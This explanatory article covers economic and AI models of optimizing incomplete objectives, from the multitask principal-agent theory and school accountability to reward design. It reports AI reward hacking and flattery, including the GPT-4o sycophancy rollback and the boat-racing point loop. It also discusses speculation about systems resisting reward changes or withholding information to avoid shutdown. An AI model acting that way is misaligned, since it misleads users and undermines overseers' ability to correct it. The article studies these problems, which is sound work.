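# Formal models of optimizing objectives that omit some of what people care about

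## What happens to the things a goal leaves out

An incomplete objective is a goal, contract or reward scheme that covers only some of what the people who set it care about. Most objectives are incomplete. A sales manager who pays commission on units sold also cares whether customers come back, and a company that trains a chatbot on user ratings also cares whether its answers are true. Economists have built formal models of the problem since the early 1990s, when Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied employees who divide their effort between tasks the employer can measure and tasks the employer cannot. AI researchers took up the problem around 2018. Researchers in both fields study what happens to the omitted part when a person or an AI system works hard at the rest.

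### A school system judged on two subjects

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 is a well-documented example from American schools. It required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 and to rate each school on the results. Many schools that repeatedly fell short faced sanctions, the most severe of which included replacing their staff. Good lessons in social studies or music did not raise a school's rating.

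In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, Dee and Jacob (2010) compared states that had no school accountability system before the Act with states that already had one. They estimated that total teaching time in the four core subjects (mathematics, English, science and social studies) fell by 0.3 hours from nearly 22 hours a week, a change well within the margin of error. The share of that time spent on mathematics and English rose by 3.6 percentage points, from about 74 percent, which they put at roughly 45 extra minutes a week. If the total did not change, science and social studies must have lost time.

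*Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (Center on Education Policy, 2008) found larger shifts in a survey of 349 school districts. About 44 percent had added time for English or mathematics while cutting time for something else. Districts that cut social studies reduced it from an average of 239 minutes a week to 164, and those that cut science reduced it from 226 to 152. These averages cover only the districts that made cuts, and they rely on officials' memories of conditions five years earlier. Dee and Jacob treat this kind of evidence with caution, and also cite a government study in which 90 percent of elementary teachers reported no change in time for the arts over two of those years.

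Dee and Jacob found that younger children's mathematics improved, most of all among disadvantaged groups. Reading did not improve, even though most of the extra time seems to have gone to English. Teachers also reported better attendance and more interest in learning, which test scores don't measure directly. So the Act improved some pupils' mathematics while taking time from science and social studies, and perhaps made pupils more engaged as well. Whether they were better off overall depends on the value of the lost lessons, which timetables don't measure.

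### Principals, agents and attributes

Dee and Jacob describe the schools using terms from principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that deals with one party acting for another. The principal is the person or group the work is done for, here parents and voters rather than the head of the school. The agent is whoever chooses the actions, here teachers and administrators. Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) defines an agent more simply as someone you pay to assist you. In the AI models, the agent is a machine, and the principal may be its designer, its user or the company that deploys it.

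*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the AI version of the problem a compact mathematical form, which is the easiest source for the remaining terms. An attribute is one feature of the world that the principal values, such as output, safety or trust. If there are L attributes, a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), describes the state of the world. Higher numbers are always better, so pollution would be entered as clean air. True utility, U(s), is how much the principal values that state, taking every attribute into account.

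In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent receives a proxy, an objective that replaces true utility and depends on only J of the L attributes, with J less than L. The others are the omitted attributes. The proxy is the agent's only connection to the principal's wishes, so the agent raises the proxy, and anything else that happens is a side effect. Employees, by contrast, also bring habits, scruples and a dislike of overwork to the job.

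The agent can choose only from the feasible set, which contains all the combinations of attribute levels that resources and technology allow. On the boundary of this set, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. For example, a school cannot teach fewer than zero minutes of science. The floor is much harder to identify for attributes such as public trust or the state of a fishery.

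These models take true utility as given, but real principals argue about it. In September 2026, the mathematician Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners who objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), agreed that understanding is the real value but answered that what counts as understanding has changed many times before. The two sides can agree that problem solving is the proxy and still disagree about how much has been lost.

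### A budget of 100 units

Suppose a principal cares about two attributes, x and y, and has 100 hours to divide between them, with one hour buying one unit of either. The principal can measure x and cannot measure y. True utility is

U(x, y) = √x + √y

where the square roots mean that each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before. The feasible set is every pair with x + y no greater than 100, and both floors are zero. The world starts at x = 20 and y = 80, and the principal tells an agent to raise x.

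| x (the proxy) | y (the omitted attribute) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 35 | 65 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 65 | 35 | 14.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first, the instruction helps the principal. There is plenty of y and little x, so moving one hour from y to x adds about 0.11 to true utility through x and subtracts about 0.06 through y. The gain and loss become equal at (50, 50), which is the best the principal can do with 100 hours. Each hour moved after that lowers true utility, which is back to its starting level at x = 80. The agent has no reason to stop at either point, because y does not appear in the proxy and any hour spent on y could go to x. It therefore continues to (100, 0).

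Moving the first 30 hours gains the principal about 0.7, while moving the last 10 loses about 2.6. The last hour adds 0.05 through x but subtracts 1.0 through y, because by then y is so scarce that each unit of it matters a great deal.

How well the agent has done also depends on what the outcome is compared with. At x = 70, true utility is 13.8, which is better than the start but worse than the best available, so a principal could fairly call the agent a success or a disappointment. The proxy rises by one with each hour moved, at 50 and 80 as everywhere else, so someone who watches only x sees steady progress throughout.

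Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the same pattern with a system that ranks posts or videos. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so true utility is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four levels at 100. The best arrangement puts each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, the agent ends with those two at about 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. Starting from a ranking with high diversity and well-being, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops. This happens whichever two of the four attributes the designer picks. They also prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually makes the principal worse off by an arbitrarily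 large amount.

### Why the question matters for AI

Developers train AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others, and they have to be able to compute the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this can go wrong. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreement to candour. OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. It had done well in the company's automated tests, and trial users had liked it. A few expert testers had felt that it was slightly off, but no test before launch tracked sycophancy.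 OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

Unmeasured quality can lag behind measured quality without being sacrificed to it. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the AI evaluator METR, concerns a benchmark on which AI agents fix real bugs and automated tests check the fixes. Four maintainers of the software reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, and METR concluded that they would reject about half of those that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Some fixes broke other code, some did not solve the problem, and others were badly written. Yet the step from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the study, mostly improved code quality, which the tests do not measure. The agents had a single attempt with no feedback, and METR does not interpret the result as a limit on what they can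 do.

Much of the AI literature is driven by a fear about whole societies. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano observes that trial and error works well for any goal that can be measured quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help has succeeded. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising reported life satisfaction and helping someone live well. Human institutions already pursue the measurable goals more effectively, and machine learning widens this gap because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies, which makes those goals much easier to pursue.

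In Christiano's account, people build proxies for what they care about, and the proxies work at first. Companies make profits by serving customers, and police forces reduce complaints by preventing crime. Later, the easiest way to raise profits is to manipulate customers and capture regulators, and the easiest way to reduce complaints is to suppress them. For some time people can notice this, improve the measures and forbid the worst abuses. But as the system grows more complicated, these corrections also come to depend on trial and error against some measurable target, and human judgment no longer controls where society is heading. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, since people really do get richer for a while. A country that slows down also falls behind its rivals.

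The story follows the same progression as the table above, but for a civilization, with pleasant early stages and dreadful last ones. It has no equations to show how far down the table a society must go. Christiano did not present it as the most likely future. In the discussion under the post, he said the median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also explained that this part of the story is about the difficulty of specifying goals and does not require robot armies.

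Some economists have since come to share this worry. Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, sees no compelling evidence that better-trained and better-monitored models will escape human control, but argues that they learn to cheat and flatter because AI companies train them relentlessly on user approval, engagement, task completion and benchmark scores. Social media companies also pursued narrow measures, and Acemoglu expects the mistake to do more harm with systems this capable.

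### What decides how bad the loss is

The outcome of the 100-unit example follows from its assumptions, and changing any of them can change the outcome. Much of the disagreement between the formal models comes from differences in these assumptions.

In the example, x and y compete because any hour spent on one is taken from the other. Other attributes are complementary, so raising one makes the other easier to supply or more valuable. A child who reads better, for instance, may learn more science in fewer lessons. An agent that pursues the first attribute might then raise the second without intending to.

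The outcome also depends on how low y can go. If y could not fall below 30, the agent would have to stop at (70, 30), and the principal would end up better off than at the start. If there were no such floor and the principal valued y by its logarithm, true utility would fall without limit as y approached zero, making the end of the table catastrophic rather than disappointing.

The outcome also depends on optimization pressure, meaning how far the agent pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value. An agent that stopped at x = 50, through limited effort or ability, would be the best agent the principal could have. Real agents do stop somewhere, and someone has to work out whether they stop before or after the principal's utility starts to fall.

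The budget in the example never grows, but people hire capable agents largely because they hope to have more to divide. If the budget grew to 200 hours and all of them were spent on x, true utility would be 14.1, the same as under the best split of the original 100. The principal would be better off than at the start even with no y left, but an even split of the 200 hours would raise true utility to 20.

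Finally, the example has only one principal, while a school answers to parents, employers and the state, and an AI system may answer to its developer, the business that deploys it and the person typing. Each may reward a different attribute, and an attribute that one principal leaves out may be another's proxy. Acemoglu raises a version of this problem when he asks whose objectives an aligned AI system would serve, given how far the interests of AI companies' leaders differ from those of American workers or people in poorer countries.

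## Why contracts and AI objectives are left incomplete

In the 100-unit example, the principal omits y because nobody can measure it. Economists who study contracts have found several other reasons for omissions, some of which apply even when everyone involved knows what is missing.

### Gaps in ordinary contracts

Economists measure contracts against the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts don't cover every case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at a price of $200. Neither side means the seller to deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

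The parties to a contract may not think of hurricanes, or they may decide that a clause about them would cost more to draft than it is worth. Some terms are also hard to enforce. A client and a consultant may both know that the consultant's work was careless, but a clause that rewards care has little force if no court could establish the facts. Since Oliver Williamson's work in the 1970s, economists have grouped the difficulties of foreseeing, writing and enforcing terms together as transaction costs.

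Some gaps are deliberate. Parties who expect to learn more may leave a term for later negotiation, or for a judge who will know what happened. A supplier may avoid asking for a clause on late delivery because the request would make the buyer suspect delays. *More is Less* (Hart and Halonen-Akatwijuka, 2024) adds a reason to leave out even events the parties can easily foresee and describe. Including a term for an event gives the parties less to argue about if that event occurs. But they also start to treat the term as a reference point for what is fair in other circumstances, which can make it harder to agree when those arise.

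### Who decides what the contract does not cover

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, took gaps in contracts as given and argued that the owner of an asset decides how to use it when the contract doesn't cover a situation. A contract can give others specific rights over a machine or a mine, and the owner keeps the rest, which economists call residual control rights.

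*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) illustrates the idea with a power plant next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and the contract does not list them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. Suppose low-ash coal would save the plant $10 a ton and cost the mine an extra $4 a ton. The mine's owner has the right to keep supplying high-ash coal, but both sides gain from a switch if the plant pays between $4 and $10 a ton extra, so they renegotiate.

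In this model, renegotiation restores the omitted attribute because both parties can see the ash and make a deal about it, whereas the agent in the 100-unit example drives the attribute to zero. The loss occurs before renegotiation, when the parties decide how to invest. The plant's builders foresee that a mine next door could demand almost the whole $10, so they may build at a distance from several mines and pay more for transport. If the plant buys the mine, it can order low-ash coal, but the mine's manager becomes an employee and has less reason to look for improvements, because her boss can veto her ideas or take much of the gain from them. Grossman and Hart, and later Hart and John Moore, concluded that ownership should depend on whose investments outside the contract matter more.

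Hart's work with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny on private prisons comes closer to the problem of neglected attributes. Governments' contracts with prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care and education in some detail, but leave large gaps on guards' use of force and the quality of staff. A company can save money by hiring unqualified guards. The model predicts that private operators will put too much effort into savings that lower quality, even when contracts can be renegotiated. Hart cites some evidence of more violence in private prisons. Competition protects quality better in schools and hospitals than in prisons, because users of schools and hospitals can react to a decline.

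### Maskin and Tirole's objection

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, noticed a tension in these models. The plant's builders cannot describe the ash problem in advance, yet they can forecast its effect on their profits well enough to choose a site. They can therefore write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

In the simplest case, a buyer will need one particular good that nobody can yet describe. That good will be worth v to her, and every other good will be worth nothing. The contract lets the seller name a good once the need is clear, and the buyer either accepts it and pays v or rejects it and pays nothing. The seller therefore has a strong incentive to offer the right good, and the parties can divide the gains however they like through an upfront payment.

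A contract is harder to write when the payment should depend on something both parties know but no court can verify, such as the mine's costs. Maskin and Tirole use a system of challenges and fines for this. Suppose the mine's manager reports a cost of $60 a ton when the true figure is $40. The plant can challenge her report by claiming the cost is $40, and she pays a large fine. She then receives an offer to supply coal at $50. If her cost really were $60, she would refuse, and the plant would pay a fine for its false challenge. Since her cost is $40, she gains by accepting, which exposes the lie and earns the plant a reward. A manager who foresees this reports the true cost, so no one pays a fine.

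Their theorem requires that the parties either can commit not to renegotiate or dislike risk. It also requires that the best contract does not depend on facts that affect nobody's payoff. Suppose hard-working employees produce blue widgets and lazy ones produce red widgets, and buyers do not care about colour. A contract that pays for blue widgets would reward effort exactly, but the parties can write it only if they foresee the colours. They cannot fix the omission afterwards, because no procedure based on payoffs can reveal a fact that does not affect payoffs. The parties can settle later what counts as a good result, but they have to specify in advance any such evidence of how the agent worked.

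In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Hart and Moore replied with a model in which the gaps do matter. The model needs strong assumptions, including that the parties can always renegotiate and cannot use third parties to collect fines. Hart later said he was uncomfortable with these assumptions. He found it more telling that, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, he knew of no real contract that used their procedure, and he concluded that people are not rational enough for it.

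Hart, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder looked for one such departure from rationality in an experiment with students. A seller's cost was usually 10 and occasionally 16. Buyers could choose a fixed price of about 10, which ruled out trade when the cost was high, or a flexible contract that let them set any price from 10 to 16 later. After a trade, sellers could pay a little to hurt the buyer a lot. Purely selfish sellers would never do that, so buyers should always have chosen flexibility. But sellers under flexible contracts often retaliated when costs were low, even though buyers offered more than 10. They rarely retaliated under fixed prices, which also earned buyers more. People may therefore prefer a rigid contract because discretion causes resentment, which has no obvious counterpart in a machine.

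### A reward function as a contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics, applied research on incomplete contracts to AI. A reward function assigns a value to each action a learning system can take in each state, so it serves the same purpose as a contract's payment terms. It is formally complete because it returns a number for every case, but the numbers are reliable only for the cases the designer considered. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle a group of targets and collect points without finishing the race.

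They match the reasons for incomplete contracts with reasons for faulty rewards:

| Why contracts have gaps | Counterpart in reward design |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every case | The designer overlooks side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering a fuller reward is costly |
| Courts cannot verify some outcomes | No known method can teach the system some rewards |
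| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
| The parties leave gaps for a judge | The designer leaves gaps for a third party |
| One party gains by staying silent | The designer withholds information to improve learning, or a system withholds it to protect its current reward |

On this view, faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and designers should plan for them as contract writers do.

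Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that even if a machine, unlike an employee, has only the goal its designer gives it, a conflict appears as soon as its reward differs from what the designer wants. The system can then get a high reward while leaving the designer worse off. They call ordinary systems with this conflict "weakly strategic". "Strongly strategic" systems, which might manipulate people or resist changes to their rewards, were speculative in 2018.

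"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" applies two results from economics to weakly strategic systems. The first is that when the decisions a contract leaves out matter most, it may be best to sell the firm to the agent, so that the agent bears all the consequences. A system that tags photographs on a social network might likewise be rewarded for the network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. Google's tagging of Black people as gorillas probably hurt the company on all such measures. This broader reward is still a proxy. The second result, from Holmström and Milgrom, is that a strong reward for measurable work can draw effort away from work that is not measured, so a weaker reward may serve the principal better.

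The lessons for strongly strategic systems are more tentative. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's way. An employee who expects to lose arguments with a well-informed boss has less reason to investigate anything, and an AI system might similarly have reason to withhold what a human would need to know before switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that willingness to ask for human input could be a sign of alignment, since a misaligned system loses more when humans intervene. But they note that such a system could ask only when little is at stake. The first reward given to a powerful system also affects what it would take to make the system accept a second one.

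### The vase and the unwritten terms

Their central argument starts with a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. After deployment, a vase stands in its path. The reward covers only boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human mover walks around the vase, even when paid by the box under a contract that doesn't mention vases.

The mover takes care not to break the vase because the written terms are only part of her contract. If she breaks it, she may have to pay for it, lose her job, damage her reputation or feel ashamed, and a court can settle any dispute between her and her employer. Both of them know this when they agree on the job, so an incomplete contract is safe enough to sign.

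Designers cannot copy this by giving the robot a list of norms, because the list would have gaps too. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that aligned systems will have to learn to predict which actions a community would condemn, and to count that condemnation against those actions. They distinguish this from learning one person's preferences, since norms are patterns in a group. Between the ages of two and three, children grasp that rules depend on context, and people come to feel guilt even when no one punishes them.

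### Where employees and AI systems differ

An employer has to work with the motives employees already have, but an AI developer can choose the training data, write the reward and retrain the model without the model's consent. The developer therefore holds nearly all the residual control rights and normally has nobody to buy out. In principle, it could directly train the model to dislike breaking vases. But training can also produce motives the developer never intended, as happened when OpenAI's thumbs-up reward encouraged flattery.

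When a contract leaves something out, a person looks elsewhere for the answer, whereas a system that only maximizes its reward gives the omitted attribute a weight of zero. Language models fall somewhere between the two, because they learn a great deal about human norms from text before they are trained on rewards. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) warn in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* that these norms are mostly Western, so a model might recommend an evening at a bar to someone in a place that forbids alcohol. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask that a model both know a norm and give it weight when its reward favours something else.

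Stanczak and colleagues define the contract between a developer and a language model as a pair (a, r). The action a is the model's probability distribution over possible responses, and r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x. Developers usually estimate r from human comparisons, on the assumption that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

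If two responses to a prompt have rewards of 2 and 1, people should choose the first about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the reward function r to fit the choices people actually made. The rewards for all other prompts and responses are extrapolations, and if they favour long answers, the model trained on them will be wordy.

These comparisons do part of what Maskin and Tirole proposed. People who could not specify a good answer in advance can often recognize the better of two. The method fails when people cannot judge the result. As with the coloured widgets, it also misses evidence about how the model worked unless someone arranged to record it.

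Stanczak and colleagues look to social norms, welfare economics and law to fill the remaining gaps. Their legal example is constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. A short constitution covers more cases than a list of rules, but someone still has to interpret words such as "harmful". Their paper is a position piece, and they deliberately leave the technical details to others. They also concede that the contract metaphor can mislead by making alignment look like a document for designers to finish, when the people affected should have a say in what it contains. The metaphor also fits poorly when they describe the model as implicitly accepting or rejecting the contract, because by rejection they mean only that training fails to produce the desired output.

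Instructions leave more unspecified when a model acts over weeks than when it answers a question. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent must ask permission, whether it may delegate work to other agents, or who is liable for any harm. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has principles for such questions. Human agents who cause harm can lose wages or reputation, but it is unclear what an AI agent would lose. Kolt doubts that the usual means of holding agents to these principles, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret.

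## The multitask model of pay and effort

A principal who knows that her contract omits something she cares about can still decide how strongly to reward the rest. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how she should decide. They started by asking why most employees receive a fixed wage, even in jobs with good measures of performance, when the standard theory of pay predicted bonuses or commissions wherever an employer could measure output.

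### Pay for one task

In the standard theory, an agent chooses how hard to work, e, and the employer sees only the output x = e + ε, where ε stands for luck or measurement error. A commission makes the agent work harder, but it also makes his income depend on luck, and an agent who dislikes risk will want compensation for that. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives the best commission for a unit of output worth 1:

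α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

Here r is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of ε, and c″ is the rate at which extra effort becomes more costly to him. If there is no noise, or the agent is not averse to risk, he should keep the full value of whatever he adds. If rσ²c″ equals 1, he should keep half. The commission shrinks as measurement gets noisier, but it never reaches zero, so the formula cannot explain a fixed wage.

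The formula also assumes that pay rises in a straight line with output. A salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target has a reason to delay sales until the next month once she has reached the target or has no hope of reaching it. A commission that pays the same rate on every sale gives her no such reason. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1987 that straight-line pay is optimal, under certain conditions, when agents can watch their results and adjust their effort. They consider the model best suited to pay over periods of a month to a year.

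### Several tasks

In the multitask model, the agent chooses a list of efforts, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), with one number for each task. The efforts cost him C(t), measured in money, and bring the principal a benefit B(t), which she may be unable to measure. She does observe a set of signals,

x = μ(t) + ε

where μ(t) is the average result of the agent's efforts and ε is a list of normally distributed errors. The matrix Σ contains the variances of these errors and the covariances between them. A task with a large variance is hard to measure, and a task with an infinite variance is impossible to measure. Pay is a salary β plus a rate for each signal:

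w = αᵀx + β = α₁x₁ + … + αₖxₖ + β

Holmström and Milgrom give the agent a utility function, −e^(−rw) for net income w, under which he values a risky income at its average minus r/2 times its variance. If r is 0.001 and his income has a standard deviation of $1,000, he would give up $500 to be rid of the risk. The contract is therefore worth the following amounts to the two sides:

Agent: αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα

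Principal: B(t) − αᵀμ(t) − β

The wage cancels when the two are added, which leaves the joint surplus:

B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα

This is the benefit minus the cost of effort minus a risk premium. The salary β only divides the surplus between the principal and the agent, so both gain from choosing the rates α that maximize it. The principal does not observe the agent's efforts t, so the contract cannot specify them. She has to take into account the efforts that the agent will choose once he knows the rates.

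To find those efforts, suppose that each task has its own signal, so that μ(t) = t. One more unit of effort on task i earns the agent αᵢ and costs him Cᵢ(t), the marginal cost of that task. If he does some of every task, he stops where the two are equal:

αᵢ = Cᵢ(t) for every i

The principal can now replace α in the surplus with the marginal costs and look for the best t. Setting the derivative to zero gives B′ = α + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σα, and solving for α gives Holmström and Milgrom's equation (5):

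α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′

B′ lists the marginal benefits, which are what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the principal. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The matrix [Cᵢⱼ] shows how effort on each task changes the marginal cost of every task, and its inverse measures how strongly the agent responds to pay. If r or Σ is zero, the formula reduces to α = B′, and the principal pays the full value of each task.

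When the errors are independent and work on one task doesn't change the cost of another, the formula splits into separate one-task formulas:

αᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + rCᵢᵢσᵢ²)

Suppose a unit of effort is worth $10 whether a salesperson spends it on selling or on customers' goodwill. If rCᵢᵢσᵢ² is 0.25 for sales and 4 for goodwill, which is much harder to measure, the best pay rates are $8 for sales and $2 for goodwill. When effort on one task leaves her less energy for the other, the best rate for sales also depends on how well the employer can measure goodwill.

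### A contractor whose care nobody can measure

Equation (5) applies only if the agent does some of every task. Proposition 1 covers a case where rewarding one task would make him abandon another. In this case, a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel her house. She can measure his timeliness, perhaps imperfectly, but not his care, which includes courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. He spends t₁ hours on care and t₂ on timeliness, and she pays him αx + β, where x = μ(t₂) + ε is the measure of his timeliness.

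The contractor finds an hour of one kind of work as tiring as an hour of the other, so his cost depends only on the total, C(t₁ + t₂). He likes working up to a point, so his cost falls until he reaches T₀ hours and rises after that, with C′(T₀) = 0. The homeowner prefers more of either kind of work, but a job done without any care is worthless however prompt it is, so B(0, t₂) = 0 for every t₂. Under these assumptions, the best linear contract has α = 0, which means a fixed wage with no reward for timeliness (Proposition 1). The proof compares contracts with positive, zero and negative α.

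If α = 0, the contractor's pay does not depend on what he does, so he works the T₀ hours that suit him best. He does not mind how he divides them, so he is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes. She chooses the division that gives the job its highest value, B* > 0. His pay carries no risk, so the surplus is B* − C(T₀).

If α > 0, moving an hour from care to timeliness raises his expected pay and leaves his cost unchanged. He therefore moves every hour to timeliness, so t₁ falls to zero and the job is worthless. The surplus is −C(t₂) − ½rα²σ². Since C is lowest at T₀, the surplus is at most −C(T₀), so it is at least B* lower than under a fixed wage.

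If α < 0, he loses money by being prompt, so he spends all T₀ hours on care. The surplus is B(T₀, 0) − C(T₀) − ½rα²σ². The homeowner could have asked for the same division of hours under a fixed wage without exposing him to risk, so a negative rate is no better than a fixed wage.

The fixed wage is still best when the contractor does not mind risk (r = 0), because risk aversion appears in the proof only as an extra loss. In the one-task model, such a contractor would keep the full value of his output, which would give him the right incentive. The homeowner cannot offer that here because neither of them can measure the value of the whole job.

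To illustrate the size of the effects, suppose the contractor is happy to work 40 hours, so T₀ = 40, and his cost in dollars is (T − 40)², where T is his total hours. The job is worth 100√(t₁t₂) dollars, and the measure of timeliness has no error.

| Contract | Hours of care | Hours of timeliness | Value of job | Contractor's cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 20 | 20 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
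| $20 per hour of timeliness | 0 | 50 | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| $50 per hour of either, if she could measure both | 32.5 | 32.5 | $3,250 | $625 | $2,625 |

The bonus leads him to work ten more hours and destroys the value of the job. The fixed wage avoids that loss but gives up the $625 of extra surplus that perfect measurement would allow.

A bonus of one cent an hour would also make him abandon care completely, which is hard to believe of a real contractor. The sudden jump comes from the assumption that he is exactly indifferent between the two kinds of work. Someone who took a little pride in good workmanship would change his habits only slightly for a small bonus. Holmström and Milgrom list this assumption of perfect substitution among their simplifications.

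The homeowner may have some measure of care, such as a survey she fills in afterwards. Holmström points out that she then has to pay the same rate for both kinds of work, because the contractor would drop whichever paid less. A poor measure of care makes this rate risky for the contractor, so it has to be low, and it falls to zero as the measure becomes useless.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest that their result explains why home remodelling contracts seldom reward punctuality, although delays are common and disruptive. Rewards for punctuality are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that homeowners' frequent design changes, which would void any deadline, could be another reason.

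They find a similar pattern in fast food. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their stores and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept what remained, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentives. A franchisee owns the long-term value of her store, so a strong reward for this month's sales is less likely to make her neglect it. A manager given the same reward could let the store deteriorate at the company's expense. The comparison fits the model, but chains may also have other reasons for choosing which stores to franchise.

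### Work without a bonus

The result depends on the 40 hours the contractor is willing to work without incentive pay. Economists who study a single task usually assume that nobody works without such pay. Holmström and Milgrom explain that this assumption is harmless with one task, because the amount of unpaid effort doesn't affect which contract is best. With several tasks, it can. Nobody can pay for care, so it has to come from effort the contractor is willing to make anyway.

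If T₀ were zero, he would do no work for a fixed wage and only prompt, worthless work for a bonus, so the homeowner would do better not to hire him. The number of hours he would work willingly also matters when care is valuable but not essential. Suppose the job is worth 250(√t₁ + √t₂) dollars. With 40 willing hours, a fixed wage produces a surplus of $2,236, against $1,669 for the best possible bonus. With only five, the fixed wage produces $791 and the best bonus $894, because the homeowner gains more from the extra hours spent on timeliness than she loses from the missing care.

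Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI systems, replacing willing hours with goals absorbed in training. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among attributes. It behaves as if each attribute the evaluation covers had weight λr + (1 − λ)w and each omitted attribute had weight (1 − λ)w. Here w is the principal's own weight on the attribute, r is now the attribute's weight in the evaluation rather than risk aversion, and λ measures how much the evaluation, rather than the absorbed goals, drives behaviour.

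In the 100-unit example, the principal's utility is √x + √y and the proxy includes only x. If w and r both equal 1, their formula puts the agent at (100, 0) when λ is 1, as before. When λ is 0.5, the agent ends at (80, 20), with a true utility of 13.4. When λ is 0.2, it ends at about (61, 39), with a true utility of 14.06, against a maximum of 14.14.

Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is above zero and the evaluation leaves something out, the agent never gives an omitted attribute more than the ideal amount of effort, and the principal gets less than the best possible result. They conclude that reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting gaps in its evaluation, is structural and not a bug that developers can fix. But the proof does not show that the loss is large, and at λ = 0.2 it is well under 1 percent. How much the result matters in practice depends on the size of λ,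 which Wang and Huang propose estimating by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation. This could understate λ, since a system may keep habits it learned under evaluation even when nobody is scoring its work.

### Teachers and test scores

Holmström and Milgrom wrote during a debate over whether American schools should tie teachers' pay to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder and take more interest in their pupils' success. Opponents feared that teachers would drill pupils in the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression. The opponents preferred a fixed salary to a bonus based on the few things a test can measure.

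The supporters' view matches the one-task model. In the multitask version, a teacher divides her time between basic skills and higher-order thinking, but a test measures only the basic skills. If teaching either for an hour takes the same effort, she will teach both only if each earns her the same pay. The school cannot pay a bonus for higher-order thinking, so if it wants both taught, it must not pay one for basic skills either. As with the contractor, this argument assumes that teachers are willing to teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus.

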